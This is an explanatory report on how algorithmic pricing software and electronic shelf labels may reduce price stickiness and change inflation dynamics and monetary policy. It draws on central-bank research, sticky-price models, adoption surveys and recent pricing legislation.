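# Algorithmic pricing, inflation dynamics and monetary policy

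## Sticky prices and why monetary policy depends on them

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or change prices. The software may follow simple rules or learn from data. It matters to central banks because interest rates affect output and jobs largely because prices are slow to change, and software can change a price at almost no cost.

Hotel prices are now among the most flexible, and haircut prices are among the stickiest. A hotel with pricing software can change the rate for the same room every day, while a barber may keep the same price for a year or more. In *This time it's personal*, an article for the Bank of England, Lombardelli and Patel (2026) put the share of British hotel rates that change at least once a month at around 15 percent in 2005 and roughly 80 percent today. *Price Setting in the Euro Area* (Dhyne, Álvarez and colleagues, 2005) uses official price records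 from ten euro-area countries, mostly from the late 1990s. In an average month, 3.9 percent of men's haircuts and 7.8 percent of hotel rooms in those records changed price. The British and euro-area figures do not form a single series, but they suggest that hotels used to set prices much more like barbers than they do now.

If more of the economy comes to set prices the way hotels do, would inflation react faster to shocks, and could a central bank lower it with fewer job losses?

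### Measuring how sticky a price is

Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises. Statistical offices measure it by tracking the prices of a representative basket of goods and services. The policy rate is the interest rate that a central bank sets to steer inflation and, in some countries, employment. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow overnight. Price stickiness, or nominal rigidity, is the tendency of prices to stay fixed when costs or demand change.

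Economists usually express stickiness as a frequency, meaning the share of prices that change in a month, or as an implied duration, the average time a price lasts. Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *Price Rigidity*, a survey of the field, compute the duration *d* from the frequency *f* like this:

*d* = −1 / ln(1 − *f*)

When 10 percent of a product's prices change each month, the average price lasts 9.5 months, or −1 divided by the natural logarithm of 0.9 (about −0.105). Dividing 1 by 0.10 gives 10 months, which is close enough for prices that change rarely. The logarithm allows for a price changing more than once between a price collector's monthly visits, even though the collector would see at most one change. By the same formula, the price of a euro-area haircut lasted about 25 months, while British hotel rates went from lasting about six months to under three weeks. Even three weeks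 is probably too long for hotels, because the formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment, and a monthly record looks the same whether the rate moved once or thirty times.

The average frequency of price changes can make an economy look far more flexible than most of it is, because a minority of prices change very often. If half of all products have a monthly frequency of 50 percent and the other half 5 percent, the average frequency is 27.5 percent, which converts to a duration of about three months. But the two halves have durations of 1.4 and 19.5 months, which average more than ten. Nakamura and Steinsson report a similar gap in American prices between 1998 and 2005. With temporary sales removed, the mean frequency is 23.1 percent and the median is 11.8 percent.

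### From an interest rate to a job

The St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Use Its Monetary Policy Tools* (2022) traces the effect of the policy rate through other interest rates to household and business spending, and then to employment and prices. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), business investment and spending on new housing and durable goods, such as cars and appliances, react much more than other spending. Higher rates also affect demand for exports and imports by changing the value of the dollar.

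Sticky prices matter at the start of this sequence because they let the central bank, which controls only the stated interest rate, also move the real rate. Borrowers care about the real rate, which is the stated rate minus the inflation they expect. A loan at 5 percent with expected inflation of 2 percent costs 3 percent in real terms. If the central bank adds a percentage point and prices are slow to react, expected inflation stays near 2 percent for a while and the real cost of the loan rises to about 4 percent.

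Sticky prices matter again when spending falls. Suppose a firm that makes kitchen cabinets issues a price list every January. In March, higher mortgage rates reduce the number of new houses, and the firm's orders drop. It sells fewer cabinets at the listed prices, so it stops overtime and then leaves vacancies unfilled. It waits until the following January to lower its prices or skip the rise it had planned. Across the economy, output and jobs fall first, and inflation follows as more firms reach their next repricing. Sales recover as prices come into line with the lower level of spending.

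If all prices and wages were fully flexible, the cabinet maker would cut its price the day orders weakened, as would the timber merchant and the haulier, and wages would fall at the same time. The cabinet maker would take in and pay out less money but sell as many cabinets as before. Nakamura and Steinsson make the same point about a monetary expansion. They note that if the money supply doubles and prices are fully flexible, all prices double immediately and no real quantity changes. A central bank in such an economy could choose the price level but could not affect output or employment. No real economy is like this. The example also depends on flexible wages, and software that reprices cabinets does not directly change the wages of the people who build them.

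Nakamura and Steinsson call price stickiness a leading explanation for the large effects of monetary policy. Part of the evidence comes from individual price histories, in which prices tend to stay fixed for months and then jump. The best price for a product is unlikely to have stayed exactly constant all that time and then shifted by a tenth overnight. The ECB's *Summary of the key findings of the Price-setting Microdata Analysis* (2023) reports work by euro-area central banks on individual price records. It finds that food prices, which change often, responded to disruptions in oil supply faster and by more than services prices did. This supports the argument but does not settle it, because the sectors differ in other ways too. For example, oil may weigh more heavily in the cost of food.

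### Two models of a sticky price

Most of the theory relies on one of two descriptions of how firms decide when to change a price. Guillermo Calvo proposed the simpler one in 1983. In the Calvo model, each firm has the same probability of being able to reprice every month, no matter how long its price has stood or what has happened to its costs. Few economists would defend this as a realistic description of a firm, but they use it because it simplifies the mathematics.

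Suppose total spending in the economy falls permanently by 1 percent. Firms that get a chance to reprice cut their prices by the full 1 percent and their sales recover, while the others sell less. Nakamura and Steinsson show that, in the simplest version of the model, the output shortfall at any date is 1 percent multiplied by the share of firms that have not yet repriced. If 10 percent of firms reprice each month, that share is 53 percent after six months and 28 percent after a year, which leaves output 0.28 percent too low. If 20 percent reprice each month, the shortfall after a year is 0.07 percent. Doubling the frequency of repricing roughly halves the total loss of output.

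This simple version assumes that a firm's best price does not depend on what its rivals charge. Many firms want to keep their prices close to their rivals' prices, which economists call strategic complementarity. The first firms to adjust therefore make only part of the change, because most of their competitors have not moved yet, and the price level adjusts more slowly than one would predict from the frequency of price changes alone.

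The alternative is the menu-cost model, in which a firm pays a fixed cost each time it changes a price. The term comes from the expense of printing new menus but covers any such cost. Each firm compares its current price with the one it would choose if changing were free. A small gap reduces its profit only slightly, so it waits to reprice until the gap is large enough to justify the cost. Economists call this state-dependent pricing because the timing depends on the firm's state rather than on a random draw.

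The menu-cost model has three implications that the Calvo model misses. First, the prices that change after a shock are the ones furthest from where they should be, so each change moves the price level more than a randomly chosen change would. Second, large shocks push many firms past their threshold together, so prices change more often. Third, if repricing becomes cheaper, firms tolerate smaller gaps and change their prices more often, by smaller amounts. To study pricing software with the Calvo model, an economist has to assume a higher frequency of price changes. The menu-cost model derives that frequency from the cost of changing prices, which makes it the natural place to start with algorithms, provided that this cost was what kept prices from changing.

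The evidence favours some state dependence, but not an extreme form. In *Consumer Price Stickiness in the Euro Area During an Inflation Surge*, Gautier, Conflitti and colleagues (2026) found that the probability of a price change rises with the estimated gap. They also found that the monthly frequency of price changes, excluding sales, rose from 8.2 percent before 2020 to 12.0 percent in 2022, then fell. When inflation is low and steady, the two models behave almost identically.

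### How often prices changed before algorithms spread

The best official baseline is *New Facts on Consumer Price Rigidity in the Euro Area* (Gautier, Conflitti and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by much the same group. It uses about 135 million price quotes that statistical offices in 11 countries collected for their inflation figures, mostly between 2010 and 2019. On average, 12.3 percent of prices changed each month, compared with 19.3 percent in the United States. Excluding temporary sales, the figures are much closer, at 8.5 percent in the euro area and 10 percent in the United States.

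The gap between the figures with and without sales is large enough to change the answer to almost any question about monetary policy, as a little Calvo arithmetic makes plain:

| Prices | Changing each month | Implied duration | Firms yet to reprice after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, without sales | 8.5% | 11.3 months | 34% |
| United States, without sales | 10% | 9.5 months | 28% |
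| Euro area, all prices | 12.3% | 7.6 months | 21% |
| United States, all prices | 19.3% | 4.7 months | 8% |

The euro-area figure that excludes sales is consistent with an ECB rule of thumb that if all firms' costs rise by 1 percent, inflation over the next 12 months is about 0.65 percent. Counting sales as ordinary price changes would imply that American prices reflect nearly all of such a shock within a year.

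Nakamura and Steinsson describe one American grocery product whose posted price changed 117 times in 365 weeks, while its regular price, which excludes temporary discounts, changed nine times. After most sales the price returned directly to its previous level, so the discounts gave customers no lasting information about the firm's costs. Price-change frequencies that exclude sales are therefore the better measure for monetary policy, and a rise in the number of short-lived price movements is weak evidence that prices in general have become flexible.

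How often prices change varies far more between products than between countries. Including sales, 31 percent of unprocessed food prices changed in a given month, compared with 6 percent of service prices. Costs account for part of this, as prices changed less often for products with a higher share of labour in their costs and more often for those that used more imported energy and raw materials. The researchers found that whether people tend to buy a kind of product online had no important effect on how often its price changed.

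The baseline has limits. The American figures cover 1998 to 2005 and are reweighted to match European spending. Both the American and European data exclude energy, most rents and some travel services. Most European collectors recorded prices in shops, so the study provides little evidence on online retail. Some hotels and airlines were also already using dynamic pricing (changing prices over time as demand, stock or rivals' prices change). Still, the study is the best available evidence on ordinary consumer prices before pricing software became common.

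### The argument in five claims

Economists at the Bank of England have explained why this might now change. *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, by Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy, reviews research suggesting that new pricing technology makes shocks affect prices faster and may let central banks control inflation with less harm to economic activity. Lombardelli and Patel, who drew on that review, accept the logic but see little evidence so far that current pricing strategies have materially changed the relation between inflation and economic activity. The argument consists of five claims, and each can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

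1. Algorithms make repricing cheap. Electronic shelf labels and online price lists plainly cut the cost of changing a number. But a firm may hold its price for other reasons, such as the fear of annoying its customers.
2. Prices change more often. Cheap repricing has this effect only where firms have reasons to use it, and the test is whether regular prices now change more often than the 8.5 and 10 percent of the baseline.
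3. The overall price level becomes more flexible, meaning that it responds further and sooner to a shock that hits the whole economy. A hotel can change its rates every day around an average that has not moved at all.
4. The Phillips curve steepens. This curve is the relation between inflation and economic slack, such as unemployment. If it is steeper, a given amount of slack brings inflation down further, and the sacrifice ratio (the output or employment lost for each percentage point of lower inflation) is smaller.
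5. Central banks have to act differently. They might need smaller or shorter rises in interest rates to bring inflation down, and they might have to watch prices week by week, because a cost shock that used to take a year to reach consumers could arrive before the next policy meeting.

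## How pricing algorithms work and how widely they are used

Pricing software ranges from a one-line instruction to copy a rival's price to models that predict what an individual customer will pay. The type matters for inflation because two shops that change prices equally often but use different software can react very differently to a rise in costs.

People still make many of the decisions. In *Algorithmic Pricing*, a survey of the field, Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024) describe managers choosing objectives, rules and limits, and a program then setting prices within them. They studied a company that runs gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums. Its managers restricted overnight price changes and kept the prices of similar products close together, so that the software could not charge $10 for a toy raccoon and $90 for a toy penguin. The managers also limited how often prices could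 change each week, which built price stickiness into the software.

### Repricing rules

The simplest programs follow a fixed rule, such as "match the cheapest rival". Suppose an online shop buys a kettle for £20 and sells it for £30, the same price as its cheapest rival. Every hour its software looks up rivals' prices and matches the lowest, but it never sets a price below £24, which is cost plus 20 percent.

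| Event | Shop's cost | Cheapest rival | Floor | Shop's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £20 | £30 | £24.00 | £30.00 |
| Rival cuts its price | £20 | £27 | £24.00 | £27.00 |
| Cost rises | £22 | £27 | £26.40 | £27.00 |
| Cost rises again | £24 | £27 | £28.80 | £28.80 |

The shop follows the rival's cut within the hour. When the cost rises to £22, the shop's price does not change, because the floor is still below £27. Only the second cost rise lifts the floor above the rival's price and so raises the shop's price. The cost rises by 20 percent and the price by 6.7 percent between the rival's cut and the end of the example. Pass-through, the percentage change in price that follows a one percent change in cost, is therefore one third.

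If the rival faced the same cost increase and raised its own price, the shop would follow at once. But if every seller of kettles used this rule, the lowest price would not rise until higher costs raised the cheapest seller's price floor or a person intervened. The rule is an extreme case of strategic complementarity.

### Estimating demand

More elaborate software works in two steps. It estimates how many units the shop will sell at each price, then finds the price that brings the most profit. Suppose past sales suggest that the shop sells 200 − 5*p* kettles a week at a price of *p* pounds. When each kettle costs £20, the weekly profit is

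(*p* − 20) × (200 − 5*p*)

The shop's profit is highest at a price of £30, where it sells 50 kettles and makes £500. If the cost of a kettle rises from £20 to £22, the best price is £31, and the shop sells 45 kettles and makes £405. A 10 percent rise in cost therefore raises the price by 3.3 percent.

That result depends on the shape of the demand curve. Another common assumption is that a 1 percent rise in price always lowers sales by the same percentage. If that percentage is 3, the best price is always 1.5 times the cost. This gives £30 when the kettle costs £20, as before, but £33 when it costs £22. Both curves can fit the shop's sales around £30 equally well, but pass-through is one third with the straight line and complete with the other curve. A programmer's choice between two reasonable formulas could therefore matter more for inflation than how often the software runs.

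In the same example, even a small menu cost can keep a price fixed. With the straight-line curve, a shop that kept its price at £30 after the cost rise would make £400 a week instead of £405, and the extra £5 might not pay for printing and swapping the labels.

Estimating demand is hard because shops tend to raise prices when demand is strong, so customers appear less sensitive to price in sales records than they are. Charging different prices at random avoids this problem. In 2025 Consumer Reports and two other groups found that Instacart, a grocery delivery service, was showing shoppers different prices for identical products at the same stores. Instacart said it had randomly assigned shoppers to groups as a test, and it has since stopped, according to Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026) of the Associated Press in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*.

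AI pricing usually means using machine learning for one or both of these steps, with many more inputs, such as the weather, stock levels and rivals' prices. The ride-hailing company Uber adopted it gradually. Staff at first raised fares by hand at busy times. Algorithms took over in about 2012, and after 2015 the company added machine-learning models for prices and demand (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *The rise of AI pricing*).

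### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no demand curve. The program tries different prices, records the profit from each and gradually charges the more profitable ones more often. In a standard version called Q-learning, it stores a score for each price in each market situation, such as charging £30 while the cheapest rival also charges £30. After each week it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

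new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (this week's profit + *δ* × best score available next week)

Here *α* is the weight on new experience and *δ* is the weight on future profits, both between zero and one. If the kettle earns a profit of £500 a week at £30 and *δ* is 0.9, the score for £30 settles at £5,000. If the cost then rises to £22, weekly profit at £30 drops to £400. With an *α* of 0.1, the score falls only to £4,990 after the first week, although it would eventually reach £4,000 if the shop kept charging £30. The program may need many weeks of sales before another price scores higher, while a manager could calculate the new price in a minute. A program that learns from experience can therefore be slow to react to a cost shock, although firms can reduce the delay by including the current cost among its inputs or by training it in a simulated market.

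Some experimental pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, but Lombardelli and Patel consider such collusion still rare.

### Personalised offers

A firm can also use predictions about each customer to charge different people different prices at the same time, often through discounts. The kettle shop might list the kettle at £30 and send a £4 voucher to customers who its model predicts will not pay the full price. If costs rise, the shop can cut the voucher to £2. Those customers then pay 7.7 percent more, although the listed price has not changed.

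Most personalised pricing in Britain is relatively simple. Lombardelli and Patel say it consists largely of loyalty cards and online customer accounts. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that companies selling tools for tailoring prices and promotions had at least 250 clients.

### Electronic shelf labels

An online shop can change a price by editing a database, but a supermarket also has to change the label on the shelf. Electronic shelf labels are small screens that staff can update from a central computer. The gift-shop company changed its prices only twice a year before it began using them, partly because printing new tags took work. Since 2015, 88 of its shops have installed them. The shops typically used the labels for about 20 percent of their product categories at first and for 60 percent by the seventh year.

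Spann and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing changes across the company's shops. For each extra category with electronic labels, the share of a shop's categories with a price change in a given month rose by 0.46 percentage points, from a base of about 33 percent. When a shop changed prices in a category, it repriced about six products instead of eight. Paper labels gave shops a reason to save up price changes and make them together, so the smaller batches suggest that electronic labels removed some of the cost of changing prices.

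Walmart, the largest American retailer, said in March 2026 that 2,300 of its US stores had digital labels and that it expected to have them throughout the chain within a year. Whole Foods is also adopting them. The labels are widespread in continental Europe, while British supermarkets are experimenting with them.

Retailers have used electronic labels cautiously so far. Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, a retail software company, told Durbin and D'Innocenzio that shops usually update the labels on a regular schedule, often weekly, and that grocers very rarely change prices during the day. Relex has a commercial interest in reassuring shoppers, but Walmart has made a similar public promise. In September its chief executive, John Furner, said that the company does not and will not vary prices by customer or time of day, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Walmart says it's not using personal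 information to set prices*. Furner also said that Walmart sometimes raises prices because a product costs more to buy or transport. The promise therefore leaves Walmart free to raise prices in every store overnight when its costs rise, which matters more for monetary policy than whether prices vary within the day.

### Surveys of firms

The best recent survey evidence comes from the Decision Maker Panel, the Bank of England's regular survey of businesses. Over the three months to January 2026, the Bank asked more than 1,600 firms about three practices:

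- Rules-based pricing follows simple preset rules, such as peak and off-peak fares.
- Market-responsive pricing uses algorithms, with or without AI, to adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors' prices.
- Personalised pricing varies with customers' characteristics or behaviour.

Market-responsive pricing is the closest of these to the software in the kettle example. Lombardelli and Patel report that 21 percent of firms used it and 31 percent expected to use it within a year. Personalised pricing was the most common practice in most consumer-facing sectors, but its definition includes ordinary loyalty schemes.

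The survey counts firms rather than prices, so a company that uses an algorithm for one product line counts the same as one that uses it for everything it sells. The market-responsive category includes both simple rules that copy a rival's price and machine-learning models. The 31 percent figure reflects firms' plans, and firms may adopt new software later than they intend or abandon it after a trial.

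Other surveys give higher figures for narrower groups. In a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries by the consulting company Simon-Kucher, 41 percent used AI software to gather market intelligence, such as competitors' prices, and 28 percent used it for "real-time price optimization". Spann and colleagues surveyed 71 pricing managers, and about two thirds worked for firms that used pricing algorithms for at least some products. Most of the managers worked for large companies, and the researchers reached them through LinkedIn and a network for pricing professionals, so the share among ordinary firms is probably much lower. About half of the firms in the survey that used pricing algorithms still changed their prices once a quarter or less often.

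Researchers have also measured adoption in individual markets. In a 2016 study that Spann and colleagues cite, 543 of 1,641 Amazon merchants selling popular products probably used pricing algorithms. Another study in their review found that 22.5 percent of the Airbnb properties it covered used the platform's recommended pricing tool. A third found that at least a quarter of the American apartment buildings in its data used rent-setting software by 2019. These figures come from closer observation than a general survey provides, but they cover markets where algorithmic pricing began early.

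### What job advertisements show

The broadest American evidence comes from job advertisements. Adams and colleagues reasoned that a firm that wants AI pricing will advertise for people who can build it. They used data from Lightcast, which collects nearly all online job postings in the United States. They selected the postings that required AI skills, such as machine learning, neural networks or text mining, and then searched those for the word "pricing" in the title, required skills or description. Their measure is the postings that meet both conditions as a share of all pricing jobs. From 2010 to early 2024 there were 24,461 such postings among about 2.7 million pricing jobs.

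Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco used the same two-step method in *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) and found that the AI share of pricing jobs rose from 0.12 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2025. The estimate by Adams and colleagues also starts at 0.12 percent, but it peaks at about 1.5 percent in 2021 and is 1.34 percent in early 2024.

The most obvious reason for the difference is that the earlier data end in the first quarter of 2024, so they miss any later surge. The definition of an AI skill may also have changed. The San Francisco Fed's examples include cloud computing, which many pricing jobs could require without involving AI. The list that Adams and colleagues used does not include it. The San Francisco Fed does not explain how much each factor contributed, so the share may not have doubled in under two years.

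The AI share of pricing jobs also rises when the number of ordinary pricing jobs falls. Between 2010 and early 2024, pricing jobs fell from 0.93 to 0.59 percent of all postings, which alone would have raised the AI share by a factor of about 1.6. The share rose about elevenfold over those years, so most of the increase came from growth in AI pricing jobs.

Job postings miss much of the use of pricing algorithms. Firms can rent pricing software from a vendor or move existing staff onto the work without advertising a job. Uber automated its surge pricing in 2012, but the first AI pricing postings in the data date from 2013, because engineers outside pricing roles had done the early work. The measure also excludes simple repricing rules. Postings can overstate adoption too, because some never lead to a hire and firms that struggle to recruit may advertise the same job repeatedly. The 3 percent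 figure is a share of job advertisements and the Bank of England's 21 percent is a share of firms, so the two do not contradict each other. The flaws in the postings data also affect later San Francisco Fed research, which uses them to test whether interest rates move prices more in industries with more AI pricing.

### Which firms adopt AI pricing

Larger and more productive firms, and those that spend more on research, are more likely to advertise AI pricing jobs. Adams and colleagues matched the postings to 4,695 listed US companies. On average over the period, 17 percent of them had already posted at least one such job. Between 2016 and early 2024, AI pricing jobs made up more than 2.5 percent of pricing jobs in transportation and 2.2 percent in the information industry, with much lower shares in construction, wholesale trade and health care.

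Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a firm does not know its own demand curve and pays to learn about it. AI pricing has a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more sales, and it becomes more attractive as computing gets cheaper. The explanation is plausible, but the data probably exaggerate the gap between large and small firms, since small firms are more likely to rent software. If large firms do lead, algorithms will affect a larger share of consumer spending than the share of firms that use them.

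### Laws that may slow adoption

Legislators in at least 30 American states considered pricing bills in 2026, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most of the laws that have passed restrict the use of personal data to charge people different prices. They do much less to restrict how often a shop may change a price that everyone pays, which matters most for price stickiness.

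Maryland and New Jersey have limited the use of shoppers' personal data to set grocery prices, and Connecticut has done the same for a wider range of retail purchases. Since November 2025, New York has required firms to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A federal judge upheld that rule against a free-speech challenge (MultiState, *Surveillance Pricing Laws*). In June 2026 the state legislature voted to ban pricing based on personal data, and the bill was awaiting the governor's decision in August. New York City's council passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, a month after Seattle adopted one (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Colorado's governor vetoed a pricing bill in June.

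Some proposals would have affected price changes directly. In January 2026 the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) described a proposal that would have made stores keep each price for at least a day. A New York bill in February would have banned electronic shelf labels in grocery and drug stores, but the bill that lawmakers approved in June did not, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*. According to ICSC, a retail property trade body, the June bill would require firms whose automated pricing systems use no personal data to disclose that they use them and which kinds of inputs affect the price.

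Since January 2026, California's competition law has restricted software that two or more firms use to set prices with the help of competitors' data. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the law also forbids coercing another firm into adopting a recommended price but does not define coercion. Until courts define it, vendors of shared repricing tools face some legal risk.

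At the federal level, the FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published in August, warns firms to disclose personalised prices where customers would not expect them. Firms would have to explain the basis for the price and the types of data behind it. The FTC says that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing, and it accepts that prices will vary with supply and demand. Public comments closed on 25 September, and the statement was still a proposal in mid-October. The FTC concedes that the current extent of personalised pricing "is not well understood". On 28 October it ordered nine companies, including Walmart, Target, Uber and Delta Air Lines, to describe how they set prices. They have 45 days to respond (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*), which makes the answers due around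 mid-December.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has issued guidance on price transparency and on how competition law applies to pricing algorithms. Lombardelli and Patel expect firms to be wary of regulators, but they suspect that concern for their reputation holds British firms back more than technology does. They cite international surveys in which British consumers were more likely than others to consider dynamic pricing unfair.

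## Which causes of price stickiness algorithms remove

A firm may keep a price fixed because changing it costs money, because nobody has worked out a better price, or because customers would object. It may also be bound by a contract, or its rivals' prices or its own costs may not have changed. Pricing software nearly eliminates the cost of changing a price and reduces the work of choosing one. It does much less about customers' objections, contracts and wages, and it can tie a firm's prices more closely to those of its rivals.

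### The physical cost of a new price

In the early 1990s, large American supermarket chains spent an average of $105,887 per store each year on changing prices. That was 0.70 percent of their revenue, or about 52 cents per price change. *Pricing Better* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews these figures, which come from time-and-motion measurements by the economist Daniel Levy and co-authors. In an average week, costs rose on 800 to 1,000 of a chain's products. The chain delayed changing 20 to 30 percent of those prices because correcting them was not worth the work.

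Electronic shelf labels remove most of this cost. According to Newsday, Walmart says that employees used to need two days to change the paper labels on the 120,000 items in a typical store, and that the electronic ones take a few minutes. Each label costs $5 to $20, but the shop pays that once, so it does not discourage individual price changes.

The menu-cost model predicts that shops with electronic shelf labels will change prices more often and by smaller amounts. Stamatopoulos, Bassamboo and Moreno (2021), in *The Effects of Menu Costs on Retail Performance*, found both at an international grocer that installed the labels in 2015. But most of the extra changes were price cuts, and the grocer's profit margins improved mainly on products with a short shelf life. It was probably using the labels to sell food before it spoiled, and such markdowns have little to do with the general level of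 prices.

Two supermarkets near Milan responded differently to electronic shelf labels, which both introduced for fruit and vegetables in 2008. Ray and colleagues studied about two years of till receipts. At a store that aimed for steady low prices, the average price change shrank from 45.3 percent to 11.7 percent, apparently because smaller markdowns replaced end-of-day clearance sales. That result is based on only 26 products. At a store that relied on promotions, the average change grew slightly, from 14.9 to 16.3 percent. This second store had already been changing about half its prices every day with paper labels, so paper labels had not made its prices sticky.

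In the largest American study, Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Evan Sanders and Robert Bray looked for surge pricing, meaning brief price rises when demand is high. They used more than 180 million observations from 114 stores of one grocery chain in four states (UC San Diego, *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels*). The stores adopted electronic shelf labels gradually between October 2022 and mid-2024. The researchers counted short-lived price rises that had no other explanation. According to Newsday, these affected 0.005 percent of products on a given day before the labels arrived and 0.0006 percentage points more afterward. In a supermarket with 100,000 products, that is an increase from 5 products to 5.6. Discounts became slightly more common.

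The chain's regular prices followed wholesale costs and rivals' prices, and any change applied to all its stores. A test for surges cannot show whether the chain now passes on a cost increase a few weeks sooner, which would matter more for inflation than surges. But Sanders said the team found essentially no change in pricing behaviour.

### The cost of deciding

*Managerial and Customer Costs of Price Adjustment* (Zbaracki, Ritson and colleagues, 2004) is the classic measurement of the other costs of changing a price. The researchers spent more than 720 hours studying a large American manufacturer that sold 8,000 products for maintaining machinery to about 1,400 business customers. They interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and estimated how long each step of the 1997 price change took.

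| Type of cost | What it paid for | Annual cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Printing and sending out price lists | $43,380 | 3.6% |
| Managerial | Collecting data, choosing prices, briefing sales staff | $280,150 | 23.0% |
| Customer | Explaining new prices and negotiating over them | $892,915 | 73.4% |

Changing prices cost the firm 1.22 percent of revenue in total. Physical costs such as printing were 0.04 percent of revenue, half the cost needed to keep a price fixed in a well-known theoretical model. The physical costs were therefore probably too small to explain why the firm changed its list prices only once a year.

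Software can do much of the managerial work of changing prices. At one firm, gathering information and choosing new prices took the equivalent of one person working full time for more than two years. Analysts checked each proposed price list against what the major customers had bought, and the calculations sometimes crashed the whole company's computers. A modern program could run them in moments. The saving would matter most when high inflation makes firms change prices often. A retired manager recalled that in the 1970s the firm issued a new price list about every six months and could barely print one before it had to start on the next.

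Pricing jobs have fallen as a share of all American job postings since 2010, which suggests some of this work has already disappeared. Adams and colleagues think AI pricing may have displaced conventional pricing jobs more than one for one. But AI pricing jobs are still a tiny fraction of the total, so simpler software and outside vendors may account for more of the fall.

Software also needs data that many shops lack. An ordinary barcode identifies a carton of milk but not its expiry date, so a shop may not know which cartons to mark down. Stamatopoulos, Sanders and Naveed Chehrazi studied two European grocery chains as they installed electronic labels, and attribute the stickiness of perishable prices to poor information about stock. One of the chains, in Britain, put the labels on 940 perishable products, according to McCombs School of Business' *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less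 Food*. Stamatopoulos adds in *Digital Shelf Labels* that customers' responses to a price change are notoriously hard to measure, which limits how precisely a program can set prices.

Since 2022, the Dutch and Belgian supermarket chain Albert Heijn, which has the necessary data, has tested an AI tool that marks down products close to their expiry date every 15 minutes.

### What customers will accept

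The manufacturer that Zbaracki and colleagues studied had spent millions of dollars on hardware and software for analysing prices, but it still changed its list prices only once a year. It had a free opportunity to change them every month, because it sent customers a monthly supplement that added new products and corrected errors, but it never used the supplement to respond to changes in costs or demand.

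Managers were afraid of reopening negotiations. When the currency of one foreign market fell, the firm lost money on its sales there, but managers did not consider acting until the dollar had risen by more than 11 percent, and they added a surcharge only after losing a further 5 percent. They also rejected a rule linking prices to the exchange rate, because customers would have had to accept a new way of setting prices. Some customers complained even about price cuts, because they would have to explain them to their own buyers.

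Software could prepare some of the presentations that salespeople took to these meetings, but it could not make a customer accept the new price. Zbaracki and colleagues studied a single firm that negotiated with other businesses, so the 73 percent share would not apply to a shop. They expect the pattern to hold for other large manufacturers that sell many products through a sales force.

Customers do not negotiate grocery prices, but they can shop elsewhere. "Selling groceries is not selling a couch," Stamatopoulos told the Associated Press. A grocer wants its customers back every week, and raising the price of ice cream in a heatwave to earn a few extra cents could drive away a regular shopper. Restaurants face similar resentment. *Dynamic Grocery Prices* (econlife, 2025) describes customers' protests when the fast-food chain Wendy's said that the prices on its digital menu boards would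 change during the day.

Some retailers that can now change prices constantly have promised not to. Walmart's John Furner has ruled out charging more on a hot afternoon or during a sudden rush for a product, according to Fortune's *Walmart CEO says that the retail giant and its AI shopping assistant* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Walmart Rolling Out Digital Shelf Labels in Thousands of Stores* reports that Walmart staff change prices over a secure network, usually when the store is less busy. Kroger and Whole Foods have said that they do not use electronic labels for dynamic pricing, according to RetailWire's *Dynamic pricing*.

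These promises are weaker evidence than the shelf-label study, since a company can break or reinterpret a promise. They also came while legislators were threatening to restrict the labels, so they may partly reflect political pressure. But breaking them could be expensive. Target agreed to pay $5 million after California prosecutors alleged that its app showed shoppers lower prices before they entered a store and raised the prices once they were inside. Target said it did not personalise prices, Durbin and D'Innocenzio report.

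Shoppers in Norway tolerate frequent price changes that follow competitors' prices. The supermarket chain REMA 1000 has used dynamic pricing for more than a decade, and prices in its stores can change up to 100 times a day (Williams, 2025). Aronczyk (2024) watched its head of pricing, Partap Sandhu, match a competitor that was selling canned mushrooms for 20 cents less. Sandhu describes a race to the bottom in which each chain undercuts the other by a few cents. Prices that fall so often must also rise again at some point, but the chain can present the changes as matching its rivals rather than charging more when stores are busy.

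Customers seem to object less to a price rise when they can see a reason for it. The retired manager remembered that buyers in the 1970s accepted large increases because they were raising their own prices too. Fear of customers' objections therefore probably holds prices back most when inflation is low. When costs rise everywhere, that fear fades, and software can speed up the other steps in changing prices. If pricing software were widespread, prices might be as sticky as before in years of low inflation but change much faster when inflation surges.

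### Contracts, rivals and wages

Pricing software does not change prices already fixed by contract. A tenant with a twelve-month lease pays the same rent until the lease ends, whether a landlord or a program set it. Software can bring the next rent closer to the market rate, and it could make contracts with automatic adjustments cheaper to administer. The manufacturer's refusal to link its prices to the exchange rate suggests that calculating the adjustments was not the main obstacle to such contracts.

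Algorithms can strengthen strategic complementarity, a firm's incentive to keep its price close to its rivals' prices. A program that checks competitors every hour closes a price gap almost immediately, whereas a manager who checks once a month may let prices drift apart. Rules like those used by the kettle shop and REMA 1000 tie a firm's price to its rivals' prices, so the firm follows price changes quickly but does not start them.

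Pricing software also doesn't change the timing of a firm's costs. If wages make up 60 percent of a salon's costs and rise by 4 percent every April, its total costs rise by 2.4 percent that month and barely move for the rest of the year. A program that recalculated prices every hour would have no new labour cost to pass on until the following April. This fits the euro-area finding that prices change less often for products with a high labour share in their costs.

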